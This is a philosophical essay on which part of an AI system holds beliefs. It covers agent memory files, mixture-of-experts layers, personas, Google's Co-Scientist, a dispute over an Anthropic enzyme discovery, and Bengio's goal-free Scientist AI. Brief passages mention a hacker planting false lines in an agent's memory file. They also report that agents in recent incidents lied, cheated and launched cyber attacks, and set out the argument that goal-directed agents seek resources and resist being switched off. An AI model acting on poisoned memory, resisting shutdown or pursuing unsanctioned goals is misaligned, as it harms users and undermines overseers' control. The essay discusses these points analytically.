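The agent's access to its file is less reliable than Otto's access to his notebook. If Mary asks for a walking tour of the town, the program may search the file for "walking tour" and miss the line about the library. The agent would then send her to Bridge Street. If the program copied the whole file into the current text every time, the file would be more like Otto's notebook.

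The agent may not trust the file as Otto trusts his notebook, either. The model receives lines from memory as text, just as it receives its instructions, and Slocum and colleagues found that models often gave up a claim in their instructions when someone challenged it. If Mary wrote, "Are you sure it isn't on Bridge Street?", the agent might change its answer. Clark and Chalmers also tentatively suggest that a notebook entry counts as a belief only if it is there because the person accepted it earlier. If a hacker inserted a false line in the agent's file, the agent might act on it, but the line would not meet this condition.

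Otto also has plenty of beliefs without his notebook, so Clark and Chalmers only need to argue that he has one more. But it is disputed whether anything in Mary's agent believes anything, and their argument can't settle that. If the agent does have beliefs, their argument gives us a reason to allow that one of them may depend on a file outside the model. It gives us no reason to say that the file itself believes anything, since nobody thinks Otto's notebook believes that the museum is on 53rd Street.

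### Why an "expert" has no opinions

Clark and Chalmers look outside the usual boundary of a believer, but the term "mixture of experts" might tempt us to look for smaller believers inside a language model. In a model of this type, each layer contains several small networks that engineers call experts, and a router selects which of them to use:

y = Σ g_i(x)E_i(x)

Here x is the list of numbers for one token at that point in the layer, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives to that output. Most weights are zero, and the computer skips those experts.

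Suppose a layer has four experts, and for the token "Mill" the router scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. It keeps the top two and converts their scores into weights that add up to one: e²/(e² + e) = 0.73 and e/(e² + e) = 0.27. If the first expert's output is (1, 0) and the second's is (0, 2), then

y = 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (0.73, 0.54)

For the next token, "Road", the router might choose the third and fourth experts. The next layer then selects from its own experts. A model with 60 such layers would make 1,200 selections for a reply of 20 tokens. The design saves computation. DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, about 5.5 per cent.

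Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that the experts all read from and add to the same stream of activity, and that every token goes through the same attention layers. An expert therefore receives the numbers for one token and contributes to a result that many other parts also shape. Training may lead it to handle some kinds of token more than others, but that does not make it a specialist on libraries that could answer a question about the address. The router also doesn't take a vote among experts with different opinions. We could call the experts "subnetworks" without weakening the explanation.

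### Weights, conversations and characters

The believer could also be the weights, a single conversation, the character the model presents or the whole agent. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers asks which of these a user is talking to. He avoids the dispute about whether language models have real beliefs by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", roughly the beliefs that would make sense of a system's behaviour. In his view, we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware.

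Beckmann and Butlin summarise his reasons. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no coherent description fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may run in New York, then Texas, then California, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports that Chalmers compares this to an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world. The post holds that such virtual things are as real as everyday objects.

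Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics and giving no account of experience. This omission would be serious in a theory of consciousness, but it matters less for belief, which most theories do not tie to conscious experience.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that the conversation contains any lasting entity. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores results from processing earlier tokens and uses them through attention. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such connections to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens).

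Some of these results work like plans. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line and influenced the words that followed. The word "rabbit" had not yet appeared in the transcript.

Beckmann and Butlin use this example to argue that a conversation that switches from one model to another involves two minds, whereas Chalmers would say that one entity persists through the switch. If the same model moves to a new server, it can reread the transcript and rebuild almost exactly the same stored results. A different model has to build its own and might plan to end the line with "habit".

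The argument is persuasive for the rhyme but less so for the library. Any competent model that read "The library is now on Mill Road" in the current text would probably give Mary the same address. Unlike an unwritten plan, a belief that depends on a written line can survive a change of model.

Beckmann and Butlin also propose that a mind might belong to a persona, a stable character with its own pattern of values and traits. The helpful assistant is one persona. Another, which Chalmers calls "Aura", sometimes appears in long conversations and claims to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin gave a model a conversation in which Aura had appeared, then edited the stored activity from the model's earlier replies to make it more typical of the assistant. They asked the edited and unedited versions ten times each who they were. The unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time,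 and the edited one always called itself a "language model". They describe this as preliminary evidence that a persona persists partly through stored activity.

Personas may also affect what a model treats as true. Beckmann and Butlin cite findings from two groups. Lampinen and colleagues found that activity along a direction encoding truth depends on the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models could play historical figures convincingly while their representations of truth stayed largely the same. A model that plays Charles Darwin therefore need not hold Darwin's beliefs, but a deeper change of persona might change what the model believes.

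Even so, it isn't clear that a new persona is a new believer. Beckmann and Butlin admit that it would start with access to everything the old one had stored. They mention Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories and we usually regard him as one person throughout. If Mary's assistant turned into Aura halfway through a conversation, it could presumably still tell her that the library was on Mill Road.

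Asking the system what it means by "I" won't settle where its beliefs belong, because a model may be able to describe itself in several ways. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers several things "I" could refer to, including the underlying model, all its current instances, and the model together with the saved state of one conversation. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes research on whether models can adopt six conceptions of themselves, including as weights, as a character and as a larger system built around the model.

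### A thousand conversations

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explains why AI individuals are hard to count. People can copy a system or split it into branches, it doesn't have to stay on one machine, and one machine can run several models. Even when we know exactly how the systems were copied, split and run, the total depends on what we count as an individual.

Suppose 200 people each have an agent with its own memory file, and each person has five conversations with it. All 1,000 conversations begin with model A acting as a helpful assistant. In 50 of them, the service switches once to model B, which also acts as a helpful assistant. In another 20, model A switches once to acting as Aura and does so for the rest of the conversation.

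| What counts as one believer | Number | What we are counting |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | 2 | Models A and B |
| A persona of one model, across conversations | 3 | A's assistant, A's Aura and B's assistant |
| A whole agent with its memory file | 200 | One for each user |
| A whole conversation | 1,000 | One for each conversation, even if the model changes |
| One model's part of a conversation | 1,050 | One extra for each change of model |
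| One persona in one model's part of a conversation | 1,070 | One extra for each change of model or persona |

Chalmers's view gives 1,000. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the three views they consider strongest, which give 3, 1,050 and 1,070.

The choice also affects who believes that the library has moved. Only Mary's file contains the new address, so if the believers are whole agents, just one believes it. If the believers are conversations, as many as five may believe it, depending on when the program retrieves the line. If the believers are the weights, neither model believes it, assuming that B's training data is also out of date.

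The whole agent seems the best candidate for the holder of this belief. Mary told it about the move once and can reasonably expect it to use the new address in later conversations, whichever model it runs on. The plan to rhyme with "rabbit" belongs more naturally to one model's part of a conversation, because it may not survive a change of model. How much of the system should count as the believer may therefore vary from one state to another.

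### What limits the boundary

If the agent is the believer, we have to say what belongs to it. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, warns that by widening a system's boundary far enough, we can bring "almost any desired collection of properties" under one name. His subject is consciousness, but the mistake he describes is a general one:

∀i ∃x P_i(x), therefore ∃x ∀i P_i(x)

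The argument is invalid because each property on a list can belong to something without any one thing having them all. A village may have a baker, a doctor and a judge without anyone doing all three jobs. In Mary's agent, the file stores the address, the model draws inferences, the search tool checks the web and the courier tool acts. These facts alone don't show that any one thing does all four in the way a believer does. The same objection applies to the systems reply to the Chinese room if its only support is that the room's parts have the required abilities between them.

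We also have found no reason to draw the system's boundary at the agent. We could include the courier, the library's website and Mary. This larger system would easily satisfy the behavioural premise, because Mary can walk to the library and talk about it.

Khadangi requires a candidate for consciousness to be one continuing physical process whose choices affect its own later possibilities in a way that no copy can take over. This seems too strict for belief. If an engineer deleted Mary's agent and restored it from a backup, it would still send her books to Mill Road, and we would have the same reasons to say that it believed the library was there.

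Sifakis offers a more practical division between an agent's "World", which includes other agents, and its "Self", which consists of its hardware, its software and the knowledge that guides its decisions. Mary and the library's website are then part of the World, and the memory file is part of the Self. But to apply the division in a disputed case, we need some way to tell which knowledge guides the agent's decisions.

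We can test this by changing the claim in one place and seeing what else changes. If someone replaces "Mill Road" with "Station Road" in the file, the agent should give Mary the new address, look up a different postcode and book the courier to a different place. This would show that the parts are using the same claim, not just that each has one of the abilities a believer needs. The model and the file together pass this test if the program retrieves the line.

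Mary doesn't pass the test, because editing the file wouldn't change where she thinks the library is. If we included her in the system, it would contain two conflicting addresses, and we couldn't predict what it would do without separating her from the agent again. The courier would drive to Station Road, but if he reports nothing back, he doesn't affect what the agent says or infers next, so we can explain the agent's behaviour just as well without him.

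The checker is a borderline case. It stopped the first order, but only by comparing a street with a postcode, and it would have done the same whether or not the library had moved. If it compared every draft with the memory file and rejected any that named Bridge Street, we would have a stronger reason to include it in whatever believes that the library is on Mill Road. The test is less helpful when several agents share a memory file. One edit could then change what all of them say and do, but we still wouldn't know whether they were one believer or several that had read the same line.

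## A team of AI agents that proposes scientific hypotheses

Long before language models, computer scientists were building programs whose parts shared one written record. In a 1975 paper, *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving Using Many, Diverse, Cooperating Sources*, Erman and Lesser called the entries in such a record hypotheses. Their example was Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program from Carnegie-Mellon University with separate modules for tasks such as finding syllables, proposing words and checking grammar. The modules communicated through a shared database, the blackboard, rather than calling one another directly. Each module posted its results there, and a new entry could trigger other modules.

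*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) defined a hypothesis as a "partial interpretation actually constructed" from the speech. Each hypothesis had a label, such as the word "any", a start and end time, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. In the paper's worked example, someone asks, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" One module predicted 292 words that could follow "are", and another rejected 277 of them after comparing them with the sound. Among the rest, "Reddy" scored 85 and the correct word, "any", only 65. But "any" also fitted in front of "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", which the program had built from the other end of the sentence. The program joined "are any" to that phrase to form the complete question.

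In Hearsay-II, "hypothesis" was a technical term for a candidate explanation with a score, so we don't need to say that a module believed the speaker had said "Reddy". When a language model does the work of each module, the hypotheses are paragraphs that a scientist might have written, and it is harder to tell whether anything holds them as a scientist would.

### The agents in Google's Co-Scientist

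Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system that takes a research goal in ordinary English and returns a ranked list of hypotheses with experiments to test them. The system consists of several agents with different instructions. In the experiments, all of them ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 models, though later versions of the paper say that newer models should improve the system.

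The generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web for papers, summarises them and looks for gaps. It also writes debates between imaginary experts and looks for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.

The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It discards obviously flawed ideas, then checks the rest against the literature. In its most detailed review, it splits a hypothesis into assumptions, checks each one separately and judges whether the hypothesis could still hold without those that fail. When Gottweis and colleagues gave it ideas that other scientists had already published, it scored their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without searching the literature and 2.38 with the search.

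The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and uses the results to rank them. The evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on those near the top, for instance by combining two or simplifying one. The originals stay in the ranking, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea. The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps the system remove duplicates and pair similar ones for comparison.

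The meta-review agent looks for points that recur in the reviews and debates, and adds them to the other agents' instructions. Suppose the goal is a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and one candidate can't pass from the blood into the brain. If only 90 per cent of reviews mention the problem, the agent's note is meant to ensure that every later review includes a check for it. At the end, the agent writes the scientist an overview of the best hypotheses.

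A supervisor agent turns the scientist's goal into a plan, assigns work to the other agents, and uses statistics on their progress to decide what to run next and when to stop. The scientist can add reviews or hypotheses at any time.

### One match in the tournament

The ranking agent uses the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. For highly ranked pairs, the agent writes a debate over several turns and then picks a winner. For lower-ranked pairs, it makes a single comparison. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the standard formula for B's expected score is

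E_B = 1/(1 + 10^((R_A − R_B)/400))

and B's new rating is

R_B + K(S_B − E_B)

Here S_B is 1 if B wins and 0 if it loses, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

Suppose K is 32, a common value in chess. A has risen to 1400, and B has just entered at 1200. B's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If B wins, it gains 32 × 0.76 = 24 points and moves to 1224, while A drops to 1376. If A wins, as expected, it gains only 8 points.

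A rating therefore predicts which hypotheses the ranking agent will prefer to which others, not how likely a hypothesis is to be true. If we added 100 points to every rating, all the predictions would stay the same, and if every hypothesis in the tournament were false, one would still come top. *EvoScientist* (2026), which describes a similar system, uses Elo partly because it needs no "calibrated absolute scores". That is convenient for sorting ideas, but we can't read a high rating as strong confidence, although we could read a high probability that way in the hollow-mask example.

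The ratings still carry some information about truth. Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on difficult multiple-choice science questions and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. The top-rated answer was right 78.4 per cent of the time. Open research problems have no answer key, so the ratings can't be checked in the same way. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system kept working, but this shows only that later ideas won more debates that the system itself judged.

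Human experts also compared Co-Scientist's output with that of three ordinary language models on 11 biomedical problems, without knowing which system had produced which output. Co-Scientist did best, but its average rank of 2.36 (1 is best) was only slightly ahead of the 2.5 average for all four systems. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

### Drugs for leukaemia and liver disease

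Laboratory tests don't depend on the system's own judgment. The largest set of tests concerned acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and asked which might treat cancers they were not approved for. Oncologists looked at its 30 top-ranked candidates for AML and chose five. The researchers added these to cancer cells in dishes, and three reduced the cells' survival.

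One of them, binimetinib, worked at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre). But doctors had already tried it, with limited success, on AML patients whose earlier treatments had failed. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in treatment, and a test on cells in a dish can't show whether that would help.

The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML, and the experts chose three from the system's list. Two had little effect on the one cell line for which the paper shows their results. The third, KIRA6, blocks a protein called IRE1α. The table gives the concentration needed for half the maximum effect, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

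| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 |
| TK6 (not AML, for comparison) | 180 |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KIRA6 was 18 times more potent against KG-1a than against the comparison cells. This is promising for one subtype, but the drug was five to ten times less potent against HL-60 and MOLM-13 than against the comparison cells. A dose that harmed those cancers would therefore probably harm other cells more.

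The system also proposed seven drug combinations. Five were synergistic in MOLM-13 cells and three in KG-1a cells, meaning that the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. The experts had chosen the single drugs from the top of the ranking, so these tests can't show how much better the ranking did than an oncologist working alone or a random choice from the same list.

The researchers asked Co-Scientist to suggest drug targets for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, among the proteins that regulate gene activity. Experts selected its three top-ranked proposals, and the researchers tested drugs aimed at those targets on small lab-grown models of human liver tissue. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the US to treat cancer.

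Gottweis and colleagues call the cell experiments a first check and warn that success in a dish doesn't guarantee success in patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) says such results support the claim that the system, in a setting guided by experts, generated candidates that did well in laboratory tests.

### An answer the researchers already had

The most widely reported test concerned mobile pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes. The same cf-PICIs turn up in several species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had discovered how they spread between species but had not yet published the answer. They gave Co-Scientist the question and some background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their discovery that cf-PICIs spread by using the tails of many kinds of phage, viruses that infect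 bacteria.

Because the experiments had already been done, this tested whether the system could find a known answer. Finding it was impressive, though how impressive depends on the background the system was given. Gottweis and colleagues describe that background as minimal, but New Scientist reported in 2025 that it included a 2023 paper in which Penadés's team had shown that these elements take tails from phages. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces were already in print and that the system had put them together. In the same article, Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said that the drugs in the liver test were already well known to work against fibrosis.

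These criticisms reduce the novelty of the results but don't eliminate it. Penadés's team already knew its own 2023 paper and still needed further work to see that the elements could use tails from phages of other species. But the criticisms affect who should get credit for the idea, because the most useful clue came from the people who set the test.

### When a sentence becomes a hypothesis

A program that printed random drug names followed by "kills leukaemia cells" would eventually print "KIRA6 kills leukaemia cells". Nobody would say that it had formed a hypothesis, because the sentence wouldn't answer any question the program was working on, and no evidence would have led to it.

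The generation agent does better because it reads papers on the problem before it writes. We could test whether those papers matter by removing the 2023 paper and running the agent again several times. If it stopped proposing phage tails, the hypothesis would depend on that paper. If it still proposed them, the idea may have come from the model's training. If it proposed something different every time, the match with Penadés's result may have been partly luck.

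The evolution agent can also form a hypothesis later, by combining two proposals into a claim that was in neither. The ranking agent only scores existing hypotheses, and the oncologists who picked KIRA6 from the list also selected a hypothesis without forming it. So Co-Scientist can form a hypothesis at different steps, but at each of them an agent uses evidence or earlier ideas to produce a new claim.

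Forming a hypothesis in the everyday sense also involves taking it seriously as a possible answer and being ready to check it. The generation agent writes the proposal, but the reflection agent checks it. It is therefore more plausible that the whole system entertains the hypothesis than that any one agent does. Even so, the system checks ideas mainly against what others have written, and people do the experiments. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* also mentions Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Robin does more of what a scientist does with a hypothesis, because its agents interpret experimental results and update their hypotheses.

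Every agent runs on Gemini, which arguably makes it the only candidate for holding beliefs. But in a debate between imaginary experts, Gemini generates the arguments both for and against a hypothesis, so an eloquent defence of KIRA6 is no evidence that anything in the system accepts the claim.

### A conclusion that most members reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group such as a court or a company can hold beliefs of its own. One of their main reasons is a puzzle about voting. Suppose three agents must judge whether a compound binds to its target, whether binding slows the disease, and whether the compound slows the disease. They agree to accept the third claim if and only if they accept the other two.

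| | The compound binds the target | Binding slows the disease | The compound slows the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule that gives all members equal weight and treats all claims the same way can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent group judgment.

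A group can avoid the inconsistency by voting on only some of the claims. If it votes only on the premises and then draws the conclusion, it will accept that the compound slows the disease, although two of its three members think it doesn't. It could instead vote only on the conclusion and reject it, but then it would have no agreed reason for its answer. Under the first rule, we can't find out what the group thinks about the compound by asking its members what they think. This is why List and Pettit regard the group's belief as more than a summary of its members' beliefs.

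But a rule that outputs "yes" doesn't by itself give the group a belief. List and Pettit require an agent to have states that represent the world, goals, and the ability to act on both reasonably consistently. To meet this standard, the three agents would have to recommend a trial of the compound, give the same answer to everyone who asks, and withdraw it if an experiment showed that the compound doesn't bind. When acting for the group, Agents 2 and 3 would have to work from a conclusion they reject. A sceptic could reply that the group has only accepted the answer as a policy, as a barrister assumes that her client is innocent. This objection is harder to defend if the group keeps to its answer whatever is at stake and changes it only when the evidence changes.

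Co-Scientist doesn't settle its view this way, because its agents don't vote on premises, but it could still end up with a similar inconsistency. The reflection agent might approve every assumption behind a hypothesis that keeps losing debates in the tournament, and Gottweis and colleagues describe no step that would make the two results agree. The system also keeps rival explanations in the same ranked list. That is sensible for producing ideas, but ranking incompatible explanations doesn't amount to a view about which one is true.

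The meta-review agent's notes are the closest thing to a shared view in the system. If the note about getting a drug into the brain were reversed, later reviews and proposals should change too. Mary's agent passed the same test when someone edited its memory file. Like the fibres between the hemispheres, the notes carry information from one part of the system to the rest. Their measured benefit was modest. Gottweis and colleagues scored how well the reviews distinguished right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The notes raised the score from 0.521 to 0.597 on one set of problems, but only from 0.629 to 0.634 on another.

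Gottweis and colleagues go further and say that the system's memory and improvement cycle act as "an emergent internal model of the scientific research process". They could test this by telling the system that leflunomide, one of the drugs that had little effect on MOLM-13 cells, had failed, and checking whether proposals that relied on the same mechanism then ranked lower. *EvoScientist* describes a memory of this kind, which records the directions that have worked or failed and supplies them when the system starts on a new goal. A group of agents that reliably used such a record could fairly be said to hold a view. On the published evidence, Co-Scientist proposes and ranks hypotheses but doesn't hold any of them.

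### A dispute over an enzyme

Scientists care who formed a hypothesis because their careers depend on credit for discoveries. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting and little-studied reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

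According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats next to the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that Anthropic's human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs.

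That headline goes too far, since nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic calls the system ART and has published its results without peer review. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks released by Anthropic. The company acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. It claims only that Claude seems to have been the first to recognise the larger system around the enzyme.

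Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he told The New York Times his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. According to The Insider's Russian summary, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago, using the same 2022 experimental data that Claude is supposed to have found by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. He is now winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies'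 models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It also said that its biology team has no access to users' conversations and that Claude had not been trained on them.

Both accounts could be mostly true. Mestre may have found the system first without publishing it, and Claude may have found it again without his help. If so, Mestre would deserve credit for finding ART first, and Anthropic for publishing the first description of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that several groups were close to finding it.

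If the drafts did reach Claude's training data, that would change how to interpret the case, and the agents' records might not show it. An agent could search the DNA step by step and notice the repeats itself, but still stop at the right enzyme because of something in its weights. Anthropic's training records are the best evidence on this, but outsiders can't inspect them. A partial check is to give the same instruction to a model that Anthropic finished training before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If that model found ART, Claude didn't need the drafts, but if it failed, the reason might only be that the older model was less capable.

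## A proposed AI that weighs theories without acting

Co-Scientist's ratings predict which hypotheses will win its debates, not which are true. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, wants to build an AI that estimates how likely things are to be true. Unlike Mary's agent, which orders couriers, or Uber's car, which steers, this system would only answer questions. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that we can imagine "pure knowledge machines" with no self and no goals. If such a machine really knew things, then something could hold beliefs without being an agent.

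### A scientist with no goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call the system Scientist AI and divide it into a world model and an inference machine. The world model takes observations and generates theories about what caused them. It gives each theory a probability, which is higher the better the theory fits the data and the shorter it is. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior probability. The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the answer's probability in light of all the theories. The two tasks are separate because it is often easier to say how something works than to work out what follows. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network.

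Bengio and his co-authors want the system to have no goals because they think almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to gain resources and stop people switching it off. They also doubt that developers can specify a goal precisely enough to rule out harmful ways of achieving it. Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that agents in recent incidents had pursued "goals nobody had specified", such as launching cyber attacks.

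According to the 2025 proposal, an agent must have intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to it) to be dangerous. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only give probabilities. A goal here means a preference for some outcomes over others, so a chess program has one because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier that learns only to match its data does not.

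Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The design has changed since then. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that estimates probabilities and an Explainer that generates statements that might help explain the matter in question. The Predictor then estimates how probable those statements are. LawZero calls this "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator". Separate program code, the scaffold, selects which answers to release and carries out any actions.

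The new design also changes the training data. If a Flat Earth Society web page claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data records only that the page made this claim in 2025. The Predictor should separately assign a very low probability to the claim itself. Ordinary language models learn from text without such labels, which makes it harder to tell what they treat as true from what they are merely repeating.

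Scientist AI is still mostly a design. The 2026 paper specifies what relabelling the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core components at scale.

### Averaging over theories

Suppose the fish in a lake are dying, and an engineer asks whether fish in the river below will die if she opens the sluice. On theory A, a chemical has leaked into the lake, and the probability that the river fish will die is 0.9. On theory B, the lake ran short of oxygen in hot weather, and the probability is only 0.2. The world model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The rule for combining them is

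P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) P(theory | data)

which gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. The rule assumes that exactly one of the theories is true and that the data affect the answer only through them.

The probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B come from Bayes's rule. If A can be stated in two fewer bits than B, its prior is four times as high. If the data are 12/7 times as probable under B as under A, the odds in favour of A fall from 4:1 to 7:3.

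Bengio's team prefers averaging to picking the best theory because averaging is less likely to miss a danger. If the probabilities were reversed, with B at 0.7, relying on the best theory would put the risk to the river at 0.2, while averaging would put it at 0.41.

### Whose 0.69 it is

Neither theory gives the figure 0.69, so we can ask whether that figure is anyone's degree of belief. The world model has probabilities for the theories but isn't designed to work out what they imply for the river. *AI and World Models* (2026) says that Bengio's world model "forms hypotheses about the world", which is fair in the statistical sense of "hypothesis", but having a set of weighted theories does not yet amount to having an opinion about the fish.

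The inference machine produces the figure, but probably not by doing the sum. There are far too many possible theories to add up, so the network learns to approximate the result. Its answers may therefore not be perfectly consistent. If it gave 0.69 to "the fish will die" and 0.45 to "the fish will survive", which total more than 1, it would be hard to say how confident it was of either. The 2026 paper concedes that the Predictor will never represent an exactly consistent set of probabilities, though people don't either.

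A bigger difficulty is that the inference machine keeps no memory from one question to the next. Suppose the engineer first puts some fish in a tank of lake water, and they die. If the two theories give the same probabilities for the tank as for the river, Theory A's probability rises to 0.63/0.69, or 0.91, and the risk to the river rises to 0.84. The machine can work this out if the engineer mentions the tank test in her question, but if she forgets to mention it the next day, the answer will be 0.69 again. The machine has a stable disposition to answer 0.69, but whatever holds the revised opinion must include the engineer's notes or some other record of the test.

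The whole system, including such a record, is therefore a better candidate for holding beliefs than either of its parts. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that the system should "report its beliefs honestly", which also attributes the beliefs to the whole. But the technical definition of honesty in the 2026 paper requires only that answers depend on the evidence and not on what the answers would bring about. An accurate barometer could meet that standard without having beliefs.

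The engineer might adopt 0.69 as her own degree of belief, but she doesn't have to. If she had seen a leaking drum by the lake, she would think the river fish were in more danger than that.

### Whether answering is acting

Bennett and Hacker hold that only something that acts can know anything. If Scientist AI doesn't act, they would say that it has no beliefs and that 0.69 is a result people get from it, as they once got results from a slide rule. On the representational account, the system could have many beliefs, because its states would stand for things in the world and combine in inference.

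The 2025 paper says that a person with locked-in syndrome, who is almost completely paralysed, has no affordances, however intelligent she is. Nobody doubts that she has beliefs. In fact, many people with the syndrome can still move their eyes, and some answer questions by blinking, which gives excellent evidence of what they believe. But such a person also wants things, such as relief from pain, and Bennett and Hacker can add that she is a human being and would act on her beliefs if she could. So the case shows that someone who can do very little may still have beliefs, but it doesn't show that this is possible without desires.

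It does support a middle position, that answering questions is itself behaviour. Scientist AI could answer thousands of related questions about the lake, give its reasons and change its answer when someone told it about the tank. A sceptic might reply that this position still depends on agency. When the engineer tells a colleague that the fish will probably die, she is usually trying to warn him. If answers are evidence of belief only when the speaker has a purpose, then either Scientist AI's answers are not evidence of belief or it has purposes after all.

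People sometimes blurt out answers without any purpose, and these can show what they think. We take a blurted answer as a sign of belief because it fits with the other things the person says and does. A pattern of answers could also be some evidence of belief in a system that doesn't prefer one outcome to another. This evidence would be weaker than what we have for people, whose answers we can check against what they do to get what they want. The system's answers might also leave out some of what the network had registered. Bengio and colleagues (2026) accept that the network might contain representations it can't put into words.

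An answer can also change the thing it is about. Suppose a bank's customers will stay calm if the system announces that the risk of a bank run is below 0.5, and the true risk will then be 0.05. If it announces a higher figure, they will panic, and the true risk will be 0.95. Either 0.05 or 0.95 would be accurate once announced, so the evidence doesn't determine which the system should give. Something has to choose between them, and that choice will affect whether the bank fails.

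The 2026 paper treats releasing a prediction as an action. The Predictor estimates what would happen after each announcement, and the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can check, such as preferring the less harmful one. The paper accepts that the whole system may therefore be an agent even if the Predictor is not. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise places the agency in the scaffold, which receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. On this view, calculating an answer without releasing it is not an action in the relevant sense.

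### Whether the Predictor would stay free of goals

One worry is that a system trained to predict well would learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio's team replies that training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers. Developers may add those later events to a future version's training data, but they may not choose between versions based on how each version affects the world. This would remove the incentive during training, though a company might find the rule hard to keep if customers clearly preferred one version.

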